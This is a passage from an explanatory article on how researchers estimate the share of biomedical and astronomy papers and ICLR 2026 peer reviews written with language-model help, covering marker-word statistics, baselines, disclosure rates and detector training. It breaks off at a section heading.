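Counting several words together raises the lower bound, because an AI-assisted abstract without "potential" may well contain "crucial". Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contain at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer style words, each in less than 2% of abstracts, gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points. A separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4 points. The average is their published lower bound of 13.5%, or at least 200,000 papers a year.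 The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on a few odd words, but a general change in how people write would inflate both figures.

The bound varied a lot between groups. It was about 20% in computational fields, 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, and 41% for computation papers from China. Kobak and colleagues suggested that the true share for the whole literature might be closer to the highest of these bounds, because the groups with high bounds might only be worse at hiding their AI use. This is speculative, because those groups may instead use AI more.

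### A tighter bound

When people often use the marker words themselves, the excess is well below the share of texts that involve AI. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tried to close this gap in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They analysed the full texts of 1.19 million papers published between 2017 and 2025 in PubMed Central, an open-access archive, and kept the list of 379 style words as their markers. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to 2025.

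In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", and the forecast was 33%. The excess is 17 points, so at least 17% of the abstracts involved AI. But 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and using AI on those cannot add to the excess. The excess must come from the other 67%, and 17 out of 67 is 25%. If authors were equally likely to use AI on both kinds of abstract, at least 25% of all abstracts involved AI.

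The same result follows from the algebra:

α = (observed − baseline) / (AI frequency − baseline) ≥ (observed − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Holzwarth and colleagues set the AI frequency, which nobody can observe, to 1, its highest possible value. This gives the largest possible denominator and therefore the smallest possible result, so the result is still a lower bound. It is also always at least as high as the plain excess.

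### Choosing the words, and turning the bound into an estimate

The bound would equal the share of AI-assisted texts if every such text contained a marker word. With a larger set of words, more AI-assisted texts contain one, but so do more human texts. With 200 of the rarest marker words, the bound for abstracts in December 2025 was only 11%, because many AI-assisted abstracts contain none of them. With all 379 words, nearly every human text contains at least one, so the formula divides a tiny excess by a tiny remainder, which makes the result unstable.

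Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried 19 thresholds. For each, they pooled all the marker words rarer than the threshold and calculated the bound for 2025. They discarded any set with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points or a baseline of 99.9% or more, and kept the highest remaining bound. If the forecast is right, each bound is below the true share apart from random error, so the highest should be the closest.

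They also treat the highest bound as an estimate of the share itself, because it usually occurs where almost all papers contain a marker word. AI-assisted papers contain marker words more often than other papers, so an even larger fraction of them must contain one, and assuming that all of them do should change the estimate little.

The formula assumes that every AI-assisted paper contains a marker word, which can only make the estimate too low. The size of the error depends on the baseline, which is the share of human papers that contain a marker word. If 95% of human papers and 99% of AI-assisted papers contain one, the denominator should be 4 percentage points, but the formula uses 5. A true share of 100% would then come out as 80%.

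Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated texts, 100,000 for a year before AI and 100,000 for a year after, using 500 marker words. The words had an average frequency of about 4% in human texts, and each was 1.5 to 6 times as common in AI-assisted texts. The procedure estimated the share of AI-assisted texts to within 2 percentage points for every true share from 0% to 100%.

The simulation supports the step from bound to estimate, but under favorable conditions. Each marker word appears independently of the others, and all AI-assisted texts use them at the same rates, so almost every such text contains several. If a real author has a model fix two sentences, the text may contain none. The simulation also takes the human baseline directly from the artificial texts of the earlier year, and human writing never changes in it, so it cannot show whether a straight line from 2018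 to 2022 predicts human writing in 2025. A null test can show this, and the estimator fails one on long astronomy texts.

### How much depends on the forecast

Suppose 99% of papers contain a marker word and the forecast for human papers is 95%. The estimated share is 4/5, or 80%. If the right forecast was 97%, the share is 2/3, or 67%. In general, an error of one percentage point in the baseline moves the estimate in the opposite direction by about

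(1 − α) / (1 − baseline) percentage points

so the large word sets that bring the bound closest to the share also magnify mistakes in the forecast. Keeping the highest bound adds to the danger, since it favours sets for which the forecast happens to be too low. The cap on standard errors removes sets whose frequencies scatter widely around their trend before 2023, but it can't detect a trend that has changed since.

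There is some evidence that the trend was already changing. Matsui (2025), in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, followed 135 terms that earlier studies had linked to AI, along with 84 ordinary medical phrases for comparison. The ordinary phrases stayed fairly stable, while the AI-linked terms began to climb in 2020, well before ChatGPT. One possible cause is the spread of tools such as the translator DeepL and the grammar checker Grammarly. If use of these words was already speeding up, a straight line that starts in 2018 will predict too little human use in 2025 and overestimate the share of text that involves AI. But the climb became much steeper in 2023 and 2024, which an older trend doesn't easily explain.

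Since ChatGPT's release, people may also have picked up AI vocabulary in their own writing, or begun to avoid it because it looks suspicious. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but believe these changes are smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing. Nobody can check this against writing unaffected by AI. According to a study quoted by the blogger telescoper (2026) in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the human frequency of marker words "stopped being observable in November 2022".

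### Nine papers in ten, and what that counts

For full papers, the estimated share rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. For December 2025 alone it was 89%, with a standard error of 3 points. The journalist 王 (2026) reports in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* that Kobak at first suspected a mistake in the calculation.

These figures count papers with any trace of AI, so a paper in which a model reworded one sentence counts the same as a paper that a model wrote entirely. Even a grammar fix counts if it changes the wording. Longer texts have more places for such a trace, so Holzwarth and colleagues also ran the procedure on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract.

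| Part of the paper | Whole part, 2024 | Whole part, December 2025 | 255-word passage, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 31% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 34% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 30% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 43% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 52% | 89% | 40% |

The last row shows how much the estimate depends on what is counted. Nine in ten papers had some trace of AI, but only about four in ten passages did. Even the passage figure doesn't measure how much of the text a model wrote, because a single edited sentence can put a trace in a passage.

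At equal length, Discussion sections show more than twice as much AI involvement as Methods sections. Authors may want less help listing reagents and settings than explaining what their results mean. Part of the difference could come from the counting method, since Kobak and colleagues found the marker words in abstracts. Words like "crucial" and "insights" have little use in a description of a lab procedure, even one that a model has edited, so the lower bound for Methods would be further below the true share than the bound for Discussions.

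Counting only papers with passages that a detector classifies as AI-written gives a much lower figure. Richard She (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, ran Pangram on papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals, excluding their Methods sections. Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. Of the papers from 2025, 12.4% contained at least one passage, typically a few hundred words long, that it classified as AI-written. Only 6 of 5,077 papers appeared to be fully AI-generated.

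The collections differ, and She's sample includes very selective journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, where Kobak and colleagues also found fewer signs of AI. Pangram misses some AI text too. Still, a gap between 12.4% and 77% is about what one would expect if most authors who use AI have it touch up their own sentences. Word counts can't confirm this, because they don't distinguish light editing from heavy editing.

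### Why 13.5% became 31%

For abstracts from 2024, the earlier study gave a lower bound of 13.5%, and the newer method gives 31%. The studies use different collections, with PubMed covering far more journals than the open-access archive, and their forecasts use different years. But Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the old method's tendency to underestimate, and simple arithmetic shows that underestimation could account for the gap.

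Suppose the true share is 31%, and a set of marker words appears in 50% of human abstracts and 95% of AI-assisted ones. The excess is 0.31 × 45, or 14 percentage points, close to the published bound. Dividing by the 50% of human abstracts that lack a marker word gives a tighter bound of 28%. If a larger set appears in 90% of human abstracts and 99.5% of AI-assisted ones, the excess shrinks to 2.9 points, but dividing by the remaining 10% gives 29%. As the set grows, the tighter bound gets closer to the true share even though the excess falls further below it.

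This also explains why earlier counts of full texts were so low. Gray (*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, 2025) searched for marker words in the full texts of the database Dimensions. He expected the patterns there to differ from those in abstracts, which are usually less than a tenth of a paper and follow strict conventions. His figure for 2024 was 12%, compared with 52% from Holzwarth and colleagues. Dimensions covers many fields besides biomedicine, but a plain excess would probably have been far below the share in any field. Counts in such a database can also rise because it has indexed more full texts.

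Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, scored 7.3 million articles published by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS by how often each uses any of 228 marker words, then compared the spread of scores before and after 2022. He estimates that AI influenced 12% of articles in 2023 and 57% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues object that this method treats the scores of human and AI-assisted articles as if they never overlap. An AI-assisted article whose score would have been normal in 2021 adds nothing to the estimate, so 57% is probably too low for those publishers. This doesn't confirm the 77% estimate, because Siler's articles cover more fields and both methods depend on human writing having stayed predictable.

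### Abstracts against full texts

Researchers often count words in abstracts because full texts are hard to obtain. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tested whether abstracts are a good substitute. They searched for 80 terms in 1.25 million MDPI articles from 2021 to 2025. The median term became 3.5 times as common in full texts and 2.9 times as common in abstracts. Abstracts were a poor guide for single words. For example, "harnessed" became more common in full texts but less common in abstracts. Abstracts and full texts agreed better when results were averaged over many words, although journal rankings could still differ considerably between the two. About 30 of the 80 terms became rarer again in 2025.

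Their counts also allow a check on the high estimates that doesn't need a baseline close to 100%. The word "enhance" appeared in 28.1% of MDPI full texts in 2021, 29.2% in 2022 and 65.3% in 2025. Continuing the rise from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line predicts 32.5% for 2025, and the tighter bound is then

(65.3 − 32.5) / (100 − 32.5) = 49%

So the excess use of one word implies that about half of these articles, or more, involved AI. An error of one percentage point in this forecast moves the bound by less than one point, so the bound is more robust than an estimate from hundreds of pooled words. It still assumes that people did not start using "enhance" more on their own, and it applies to one publisher, MDPI, whose authors seem to use AI more than most. In the abstracts that Kobak and colleagues studied, the bound was 21% for MDPI and 13.5% overall.

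### Differences between countries

Holzwarth and colleagues also estimated the share by the country of the first author's institution, using one fixed set of 251 marker words, which is smaller than the best set for full papers. The smaller set gives an estimate of 68% for all papers in 2025 instead of 77%, so the country figures can be compared with one another but not with the main results.

| Country or group | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | Papers with a marker word, 2025 | Estimated AI share, 2025 |
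|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 96% | 85% |
| China | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| Taiwan | 77% | 96% | 80% |
| Japan | 68% | 86% | 55% |
| Germany | 90% | 96% | 53% |
| United States | 93% | 97% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 95% | 28% |
| Mainly English-speaking countries | 92% | 96% | 37% |
| All other countries | 79% | 95% | 72% |

Before ChatGPT, authors in mainly English-speaking countries used the marker words more than others did. By 2025 the difference had almost vanished, as one would expect if authors elsewhere were using models to translate or polish their English. Japan is a partial exception, because it had the lowest starting point in the table but has only a moderate estimate.

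The estimate for English-speaking countries is much more sensitive to forecast error than the estimate for other countries. The table implies a forecast of about 94% for English-speaking countries, where each percentage point of error moves the estimate by about 10 points. For the other countries, the implied forecast is about 82%, and a point of error moves the estimate by less than 2 points. The reported standard errors, of 3 and 2 points, don't account for a change in human writing habits. Still, a small forecast error could not erase the contrast between the groups, because the English-speaking share would reach 72% only if the fraction of human papers with a marker word had dropped from 92% to about 86%.

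The meaning of this contrast is less certain. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use AI just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the words it overuses. Their AI-assisted papers would then contain fewer marker words, and the method would miss more of them. Detector counts by She show the same order, with AI passages in 32% of papers from South Korea, 26% from China and 7.4% from the United States. But heavy editing can also hide AI text from a detector.

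Measuring every country against the same standard is also risky. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, found that a benchmark pooled across countries and fields counts older differences in style as AI use, and produces large distortions even for papers from before language models. Holzwarth and colleagues avoid this by comparing each country with its own past. Readers may still suspect individual authors because of a national percentage, but the estimate cannot support that.

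### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys provide a check that doesn't depend on vocabulary, and Holzwarth and colleagues compare their results with ten of them. In the 2023 surveys, between 20% and 27% of respondents reported using AI for text. In 2024 the answers depended heavily on the question. In one survey of 5,229 researchers, 28% said they had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. In another, of 816, half said they had used it to fix grammar or rephrase. By mid-2025, 71% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley reported using AI for writing assistance.

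Holzwarth and colleagues say that figure agrees well with their own, and add that people probably under-report their AI use. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because surveys count researchers and the word method counts papers. Most biomedical papers have several authors, and it takes only one of them using AI to leave a trace. If three people work on each paper and each independently uses AI on 40% of their papers, 78% of the papers will involve AI. But someone who says yes in a survey may have used AI on only one paper out of five.

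In a larger survey from March 2026, 44.6% of 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions said they use AI every time or almost every time they polish or edit a paper, according to the Japanese series *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*. With several authors per paper, the share of papers involving AI could be well above half, but the survey result can't be used to distinguish 70% from 89%.

Authors disclose far less AI use in their papers. Tara Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, in a data analysis for Epoch AI titled *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*. Many journals don't ask authors to declare minor AI copy-editing, so a paper with undeclared traces of AI may not break any rule.

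## Astronomy papers: an unknown human baseline and fading marker words

The biomedical estimates depend on a forecast of how people would write today without AI. Saad and Ting (2026) measured how much changing that forecast alters the estimate for astronomy. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, they analysed the full texts of 207,111 papers that appeared on arXiv between January 2015 and June 2026. They estimate that 54% of the 2025 papers show traces of AI-assisted writing, but other reasonable assumptions about human writing raise the figure by up to 26 percentage points. *Delving into the Utilisation of ChatGPT in Scientific Publications in Astronomy* (2024) had already searched the field's papers for words that ChatGPT favours, but Saad and Ting were the first to estimate the share of papers written with AI assistance.

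### One rise, many possible shares

Saad and Ting counted uses of 38 marker words taken from earlier studies of other fields. Some, such as "delve" and "tapestry", are rare in astronomy, while others, such as "robust" and "comprehensive", have everyday scientific uses. In 2025, astronomers used these words 2.6 times as often per thousand words as they did in 2015–2019.

To turn the rise into a share, one also needs to know the strength of the trace, s, which is how many times as often the marker words occur in AI-assisted papers as in human ones. If human writing has not changed, then

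rise in marker words = 1 + α × (s − 1)

A rise of 2.6 fits a share of 80% with a trace of 3, because 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. It fits a share of 40% with a trace of 5, or a share of 20% with a trace of 9, equally well. As with the peer reviews, we cannot tell from the total count whether many papers were lightly edited or a few were heavily edited.

We also don't know how often people would now use these words without AI. If they would use them 1.3 times as often as before, AI accounts only for the remaining factor of 2.6 / 1.3 = 2. With a trace of 3, the share is then 50% instead of 80%.

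Counts from single papers would help more if papers with a strong trace stood out from the rest, but people differ so much in how often they use marker words that the two groups overlap heavily. Earlier methods rely on an assumption instead. Liang's team fixed the strength of the trace by generating reference AI text, and the excess-word method sets the unknown AI frequency to its maximum.

### Papers of known origin

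Saad and Ting start from the number of marker words they would expect in each paper:

expected count in a human paper = length × human rate for that subject and quarter

expected count in an AI-assisted paper = expected count in a human paper × s

Because the expected count grows with length, five marker words in a short paper are stronger evidence of AI than five in a long one. Real counts scatter around the expected count, so the model assigns each possible count K a probability P(K) for human papers and Q(K) for AI-assisted ones. The overall probability of K is then (1 − α)P(K) + αQ(K), as in the peer-review method, but with whole papers instead of sentences. Both α and s can change every quarter and differ between eight subject areas.

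Saad and Ting treat the 106,000 papers from before 2020 as known human text. They set α to zero for those years and use the papers to estimate how often people use the marker words, how this varies by subject and how it was already changing.

To collect text known to be AI-assisted, Saad and Ting looked for papers whose authors declare that they used a language model. Their program searched every paper for a sentence that names such a tool, mentions writing or editing, and states that the authors used it. It had to distinguish Google's Gemini from the Gemini telescopes, and Anthropic's Claude from colleagues called Claude. It found no matches in roughly 160,000 papers from before 2023, when no such declaration could exist. Saad and Ting then read every matching sentence and discarded the false matches, which left 392 papers in their sample. Nearly all of these authors say they used the model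 for grammar, clarity or language editing. These papers are a more realistic reference than AI text that researchers generate themselves, because they come from the models and prompts that astronomers actually used.

A declaration settles that a paper is AI-assisted, but silence settles nothing. If ρ is the fraction of authors of AI-assisted papers who declare it, the two kinds of paper enter the calculation as

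declared paper: α × ρ × Q(K)

silent paper: (1 − α) × P(K) + α × (1 − ρ) × Q(K)

The fit finds the shares and traces that best explain all the counts, while keeping s close to what the declared papers of the same period show. This constraint separates many faint traces from a few strong ones. For 2025, a simplified calculation divides the rise in the whole collection, 2.6 − 1, by the rise in declared papers and gives 61%. That implies declared papers used the marker words about 3.6 times as often as human papers did before 2020.

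To test the method, Saad and Ting took real papers from before 2020, raised the marker counts in a known fraction of them and tried to recover that fraction. With a trace of 2.5 or more, the estimates were within about three percentage points of the true fraction, even without declared papers. With a trace of 1.5, the estimates scattered widely unless the simulation included declared papers, in which case the average estimate was within six percentage points when the true fraction was 15% or more. Because the test supplies the correct human baseline, it doesn't measure errors in the forecast.

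It also assumes that authors who declare AI use are typical of those who use it without declaring it. An author who declares it may have run the whole paper through a model, while one who doesn't may have had it fix a single paragraph. If the trace of AI is twice as strong in declared papers as in undeclared AI-assisted ones, the estimate for 2025 rises by 22 points, because it takes more faintly marked papers to produce the same total. If the trace is half as strong, the estimate falls by 4 points. Nobody can measure this ratio, because nobody knows which authors used AI without declaring it.

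### Three continuations of the human baseline

Saad and Ting run the whole calculation with three versions of the human baseline for the years after 2020. The linear version continues the trend from before 2020, when the marker words were already becoming more common. The frozen version holds human use at its 2020 level, so every later increase is counted as AI use. The tracked version changes the baseline by as much as the use of a set of neutral astronomy words changed.

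The linear version gives the lowest share for 2025, 54%, with a statistical uncertainty of 8 points either way. The frozen version gives the highest, 80%, and the tracked version falls in between. Saad and Ting use the linear version for their main results because they see no reason for ordinary changes in vocabulary to have stopped in 2020. It puts the share at 20% in 2024 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Its estimates for 2025 range from 44% in papers on instruments to 65% in cosmology.

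They give the error from the baseline as +26 and −0 percentage points. The zero means only that none of their three versions of the baseline puts the share below 54%. The true share could still be lower if human use of the marker words has grown faster than it did before 2020. Across all the variants they tried, including changes to the calibration, the lowest estimate for 2025 was 36%.

Two other figures in the paper look inconsistent with the 54%. Saad and Ting write that holding the trace constant over time "lowers" the estimate to 56%, and elsewhere they give 67% for the same 38 words and the same linear baseline. They probably fitted the model in two ways. A slow, more exact calculation produced the main results, while a quick approximation, which is 13 points too high for 2025, produced most of the variants. The quick method therefore gives 67% where the slow one gives 54%, and holding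 the trace constant lowers the 67% by 11 points. The same drop would lower the main result to about 43%.

This also affects how to read a second test, in which they replaced the borrowed marker words with 34 words from astronomy papers. They chose words that had risen at least 60% above their forecast in 2023 and 2024 and, to exclude words that rose because of a discovery, had spread across all eight subject areas. They did not use data from 2025 and 2026 to choose the words, and in those years 32 of the 34 were still more than 20% above their forecast. This list gives a share of 80% for 2025, which probably corresponds to about 67% on the scale of the main result. Words that suit astronomy may detect more AI editing than borrowed ones do, but a list of words that rose above their forecasts will also include any that people in every subfield began to use more for reasons unrelated to AI.

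The 87% for early 2026 seems less secure than the 54%. Saad and Ting report that, compared with the baseline, the marker words then appeared about 2.5 times as often in the collection and about 3 times as often in declared papers. They say the one-line calculation agrees with the full model to within a few points, but with these rounded figures it gives (2.5 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 75%.

### Neutral words that appear to show AI use

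Saad and Ting ran a null test on the method of Holzwarth and colleagues, which checks whether a paper contains a word but not how often. They used ten words that give no sign of AI use, such as "galaxy", "observed" and "temperature". These produced an apparent AI share of 51%, compared with 47% for the 38 marker words. Fifteen ordinary academic words, such as "considerable" and "typical", gave about the same share as the neutral words.

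Saad and Ting trace the false signal to the length of the papers. The median text grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Suppose astronomers have always used some word once in every 4,500 words on average. If its uses are spread at random, the chance that a paper contains it is

1 − e^(−length / 4,500)

A word that people use on average once every 4,500 words should appear in about 63% of papers that are 4,500 words long and 76% of papers that are 6,400 words long. An analyst who takes the 63% as the human baseline for the longer papers will get an AI share of (76 − 63) / (100 − 63), or about 35%, even though only the papers' length has changed. For a word that is twice as common, the false share is 57%.

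The real method extends a trend instead of using the 2015 frequency, so it partly accounts for papers getting longer, and length alone may not explain the full 51%. Pooling several words probably makes the error larger. Nearly every astronomy paper contains at least one of ten words as common as "observed". If the forecast is 99.0% and the actual figure is 99.5%, that half-point difference gives an apparent share of 50%.

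This casts some doubt on Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 involved AI, because they used the same method on full papers. Their estimates for 255-word passages avoid the problem, since the length is fixed. Running neutral biomedical words through the full-paper calculation would show how much of the 89%, if any, comes from length. In astronomy, the method gave a lower share for the marker words than Saad and Ting's own model did, so the failed null test doesn't mean that it always overestimates.

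Counting words relative to length removes most of this error, but not the trade-off between share and strength. When Saad and Ting ran the neutral words through their own model without the declared papers, it put 57% of papers in the supposedly AI-assisted group. The neutral words had become slightly more common, and a model that estimates both share and strength can fit a small rise with a large share and a very low strength. For instance, a rise of 6% fits a share of 60% with a strength of 1.1.

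Including the declared papers removes the false 57%. Declared papers use the neutral words only 1.05 to 1.2 times as often as human papers, so these words barely distinguish the two groups and the model can't determine a share from them. This is weaker evidence than a null test that returns zero. The more direct evidence is that the rate of neutral words per thousand words changed by roughly a tenth as much as the rate of marker words.

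### Whether language would have changed anyway

telescoper, who edits an astrophysics journal, objects that the analysis seems to blame AI for every change in vocabulary since late 2022, although language was changing long before. He would like to see the same comparison between 2006–2010 and 2011–2015, when any difference must have other causes.

Scientific writing changes even without AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The median paper grew from 2,704 words in the 1980s to 10,973 in 2026, use of the passive voice fell by almost half, and authors now refer to themselves about twice as often. Most of these changes were under way well before language models.

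The objection applies to the frozen baseline, but the main estimate already subtracts a continuing trend, so it would mostly exclude gradual change like that at CHI. Saad and Ting also treated all papers up to ChatGPT's release as human, instead of only those from before 2020, and the estimate moved by 4 points. Any departure from the earlier trend in the years between therefore made little difference. The comparison telescoper proposes would be a tougher test, because it would show how far off a straight-line forecast can be after several years without any AI. The catalogue Saad and Ting used goes back to 1992, so someone could run this test.

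*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) offers more direct evidence and attributes the change in style to language models. It compares changes in word use over time with the changes made when a language model paraphrases the same texts. Paraphrasing keeps the topic constant, so the comparison can separate new style from new subjects.

People may still have picked up the vocabulary by reading AI-assisted papers, without using a model themselves. Saad and Ting acknowledge this, and argue that it makes their estimate more cautious when it affects neutral words, because the tracked baseline then absorbs the change. But if people adopt the marker words, the method overestimates AI use, because the linear baseline comes only from older writing and their papers would be counted as AI-assisted. Saad and Ting call their figures a floor because AI help with code or ideas leaves no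 trace in the wording, and because authors can edit out the traces that AI does leave. Those omissions lower the estimate, but they don't guarantee that it is a floor if human vocabulary has also shifted.

### Marker words that lose their strength

In Saad and Ting's main fit, AI-assisted papers used the marker words 3.5 times as often as the human baseline in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. Ignoring this decline makes the estimated share of AI-assisted papers too low, as using an outdated reference model does. If 87% of papers are AI-assisted and the ratio is 1.5, marker words occur 1 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 1.435 times as often as the baseline across all papers. Someone who still assumed a ratio of 3.5 would calculate a share of 0.435 / 2.5, or 17%.

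Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, had documented the beginning of this decline in about 1.3 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words became rarer from April 2024, just after two papers from Liang's team had drawn attention to such words. "Significant" and "additionally" kept rising, while "is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to avoid, kept falling.

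They believe that authors had learned to avoid words with a bad reputation. Another research group had attributed the decline to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, but it began a month earlier, and a new model would take some time to affect published abstracts. Authors went on using "significant", which Geng and Trotta had named as an AI favourite that spring in a paper that attracted far fewer citations. The word is also so common that it arouses little suspicion. The timing is good evidence about the first drop but weaker evidence about later years, since newer models have also stopped favouring "delve", as a later study by Geng and others found.

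Avoiding marker words takes little effort. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing", the words became much less frequent but didn't vanish. An author can also delete them afterwards.

The 38 words in the astronomy study do not fade together. "Delve" peaks in 2024 and then falls back towards its old level, while "underscore" and "notably" are still rising in 2026. Saad and Ting therefore estimate one trace for the whole list and use the declared papers to track how it changes.

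Part of the fall in the trace from 3.5 to 1.5 seems to come from the assumed baseline. In early 2026 the whole collection used the marker words about 2.5 times as often as before 2020, but an AI share of 87% with a trace of 1.5 would raise their use only 1.4 times. The linear version must therefore assume that people would use these words about 1.7 times as often as before 2020 even without AI. The declared papers provide a check that doesn't depend on this assumption. Their trace, measured against the rate before 2020, has ranged from 2.6 to 6.8 and was about 3 in 2026. AI-assisted papers have therefore probably become harder to recognise, but how much harder depends on the baseline forecast.

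Geng and Trotta recommend dealing with this by counting common words, because authors don't think to avoid them. But AI usually changes the frequency of a common word by only a small factor, so the forecast has to be very accurate. Saad and Ting say they would not trust a share estimated from words that show only a weak trace of AI.

### Declared and estimated use

Only 0.81% of the astronomy papers from 2025 declare that the authors used a language model for the writing. An estimated 54% have a trace of AI, so there is about one declaration for every 66 such papers.

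Saad and Ting checked the closing passages of 150 papers in which their search had found no declaration, and they found none either. They conclude that nearly all the papers counted as having no declaration really have none. The check shows that undetected declarations can't close the gap, but it is too small to determine the ratio precisely. With no misses in 150 papers, up to 2% of papers could contain a declaration that the search overlooked, which is more than the 0.81% in which it found one. At 2%, the ratio would be closer to one in 19.

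In a study of more than 75,000 papers from many journals, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University found a similar gap. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*, 76 papers since 2023 disclosed using AI writing tools, about one for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI. About 70% of the journals had AI policies, but The Scientist reports that most papers with signs of AI did not disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy.

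Declarations are far more common in some other collections. The 17% that Abrishami found among biology preprints is nearly as high as the share that acknowledge specialised AI tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the rate in mathematics jumped within months. In September 2026 the mathematician Hendrik De Bie read all 152 new preprints from one week in two areas of mathematics. De Bie's *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) counts 53 that declared AI use for the mathematics itself and 8 that declared it only for things like language or figures.

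| Papers | Share that declare AI use | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers since 2023 (Times Higher Education) | 0.1% | Writing tools |
| Astronomy papers, 2025 (Saad and Ting) | 0.81% | Writing and editing |
| Biology preprints (Abrishami) | 17% | Any use of a language model |
| Mathematics preprints, April 2026 (Abrishami) | 4% | Any AI use |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 (Abrishami) | 25% | Any AI use |
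| Two areas of mathematics, September 2026 (De Bie) | 40% | Any AI use |

The rows count different things, so they don't show that biologists are 20 times as likely as astronomers to disclose using AI. The 0.81% leaves out astronomers who acknowledge a model's help with code, while the 17% presumably includes biologists who do. The mathematics figures are also from 2026, when AI had begun to contribute to proofs, and authors may feel obliged to acknowledge that kind of help but not help with punctuation. In August, 6% of mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

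Saad and Ting do not see the gap in astronomy as large-scale misconduct, since most journals allow the language editing that authors describe. They think authors stay silent to avoid stigma. They also argue that journals can't enforce a ban by looking for a fading trace, and would do better to make disclosure normal.

The estimates would also improve if more authors disclosed whether they used AI, especially those who did not. In De Bie's sample, 85 papers had no statement and only 6 said that the authors had used no AI. Saad and Ting came across 13 such denials in their whole catalogue and set them aside. De Bie recommends that authors state non-use explicitly, and reports that the publisher Springer has told his journal it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Papers with credible denials would provide recent human writing, which no study of marker words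 has had since 2022. Their authors might not be typical, and some of the denials would be false, but even a few thousand such papers would show whether people now use words like "notably" more often without a model's help.

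## Reviews at ICLR 2026: counting the texts a detector flags

Word counts can estimate the AI share of a conference's reviews, but they label single reviews badly. By late 2025 the best detectors could reliably label texts that a model had written in full, so researchers could estimate the share by running a detector on every review and counting the flags.

Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, submitted work to ICLR 2026 and received reviews that he called "very verbose with lots of bullet points". The reviews also asked for analyses that reviewers in the field don't normally request, according to Miryam Naddaf's report for *Nature*, *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). Neubig offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the submissions and reviews, and Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram Labs, replied the next day.

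Pangram scanned 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. It labelled 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). Pangram sells the detector, so it benefits commercially from an alarming number and from a reputation for accuracy. But it published its labels for the reviews, which allowed other researchers to test them.

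The papers themselves contained less AI text. Pangram split each paper into segments and found that 9% had AI text in more than half of their segments. That figure may be slightly low because the conference had removed some fully AI-generated papers before the scan.

ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use a model to improve their writing if they disclosed it, but having one write the whole review could violate the code of ethics. In its first response, ICLR said it would use detectors to pick out suspicious reviews and rely on area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, to identify the bad ones. Reviewers responsible for false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

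The organisers then ran two detectors on all the reviews. In its retrospective, ICLR says it told area chairs only about reviews that both detectors had labelled as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to treat the labels as one sign of low quality. Requiring both detectors to agree lowers the risk of a false accusation but misses more AI-generated reviews, so the number of reviews flagged by both would be a poor basis for estimating the AI-generated share.

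### How the detector is trained

Pangram's detector is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI text. Emi and Spero (2024) pair human texts with "synthetic mirrors", AI texts on the same subject and of similar length. Without this pairing, the network might learn to tell texts apart by topic or length instead of by whether a human or an AI wrote them.

After a first round of training, Emi and Spero run the network on many more human texts and collect the ones it wrongly flags. They add these texts and their mirrors to the training data and train the network again. This procedure, called hard negative mining, concentrates the training on human writing that resembles AI writing. They report that it cuts the false-positive rate by orders of magnitude for kinds of text where they have plenty of human examples.

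For the ICLR reviews, Pangram used a newer model called EditLens, which estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. It sorts texts into five classes: fully human, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. The last class is the top of a scale of editing, so a reviewer whose text is placed there may still have contributed ideas.

### From 21% flagged to an estimated share

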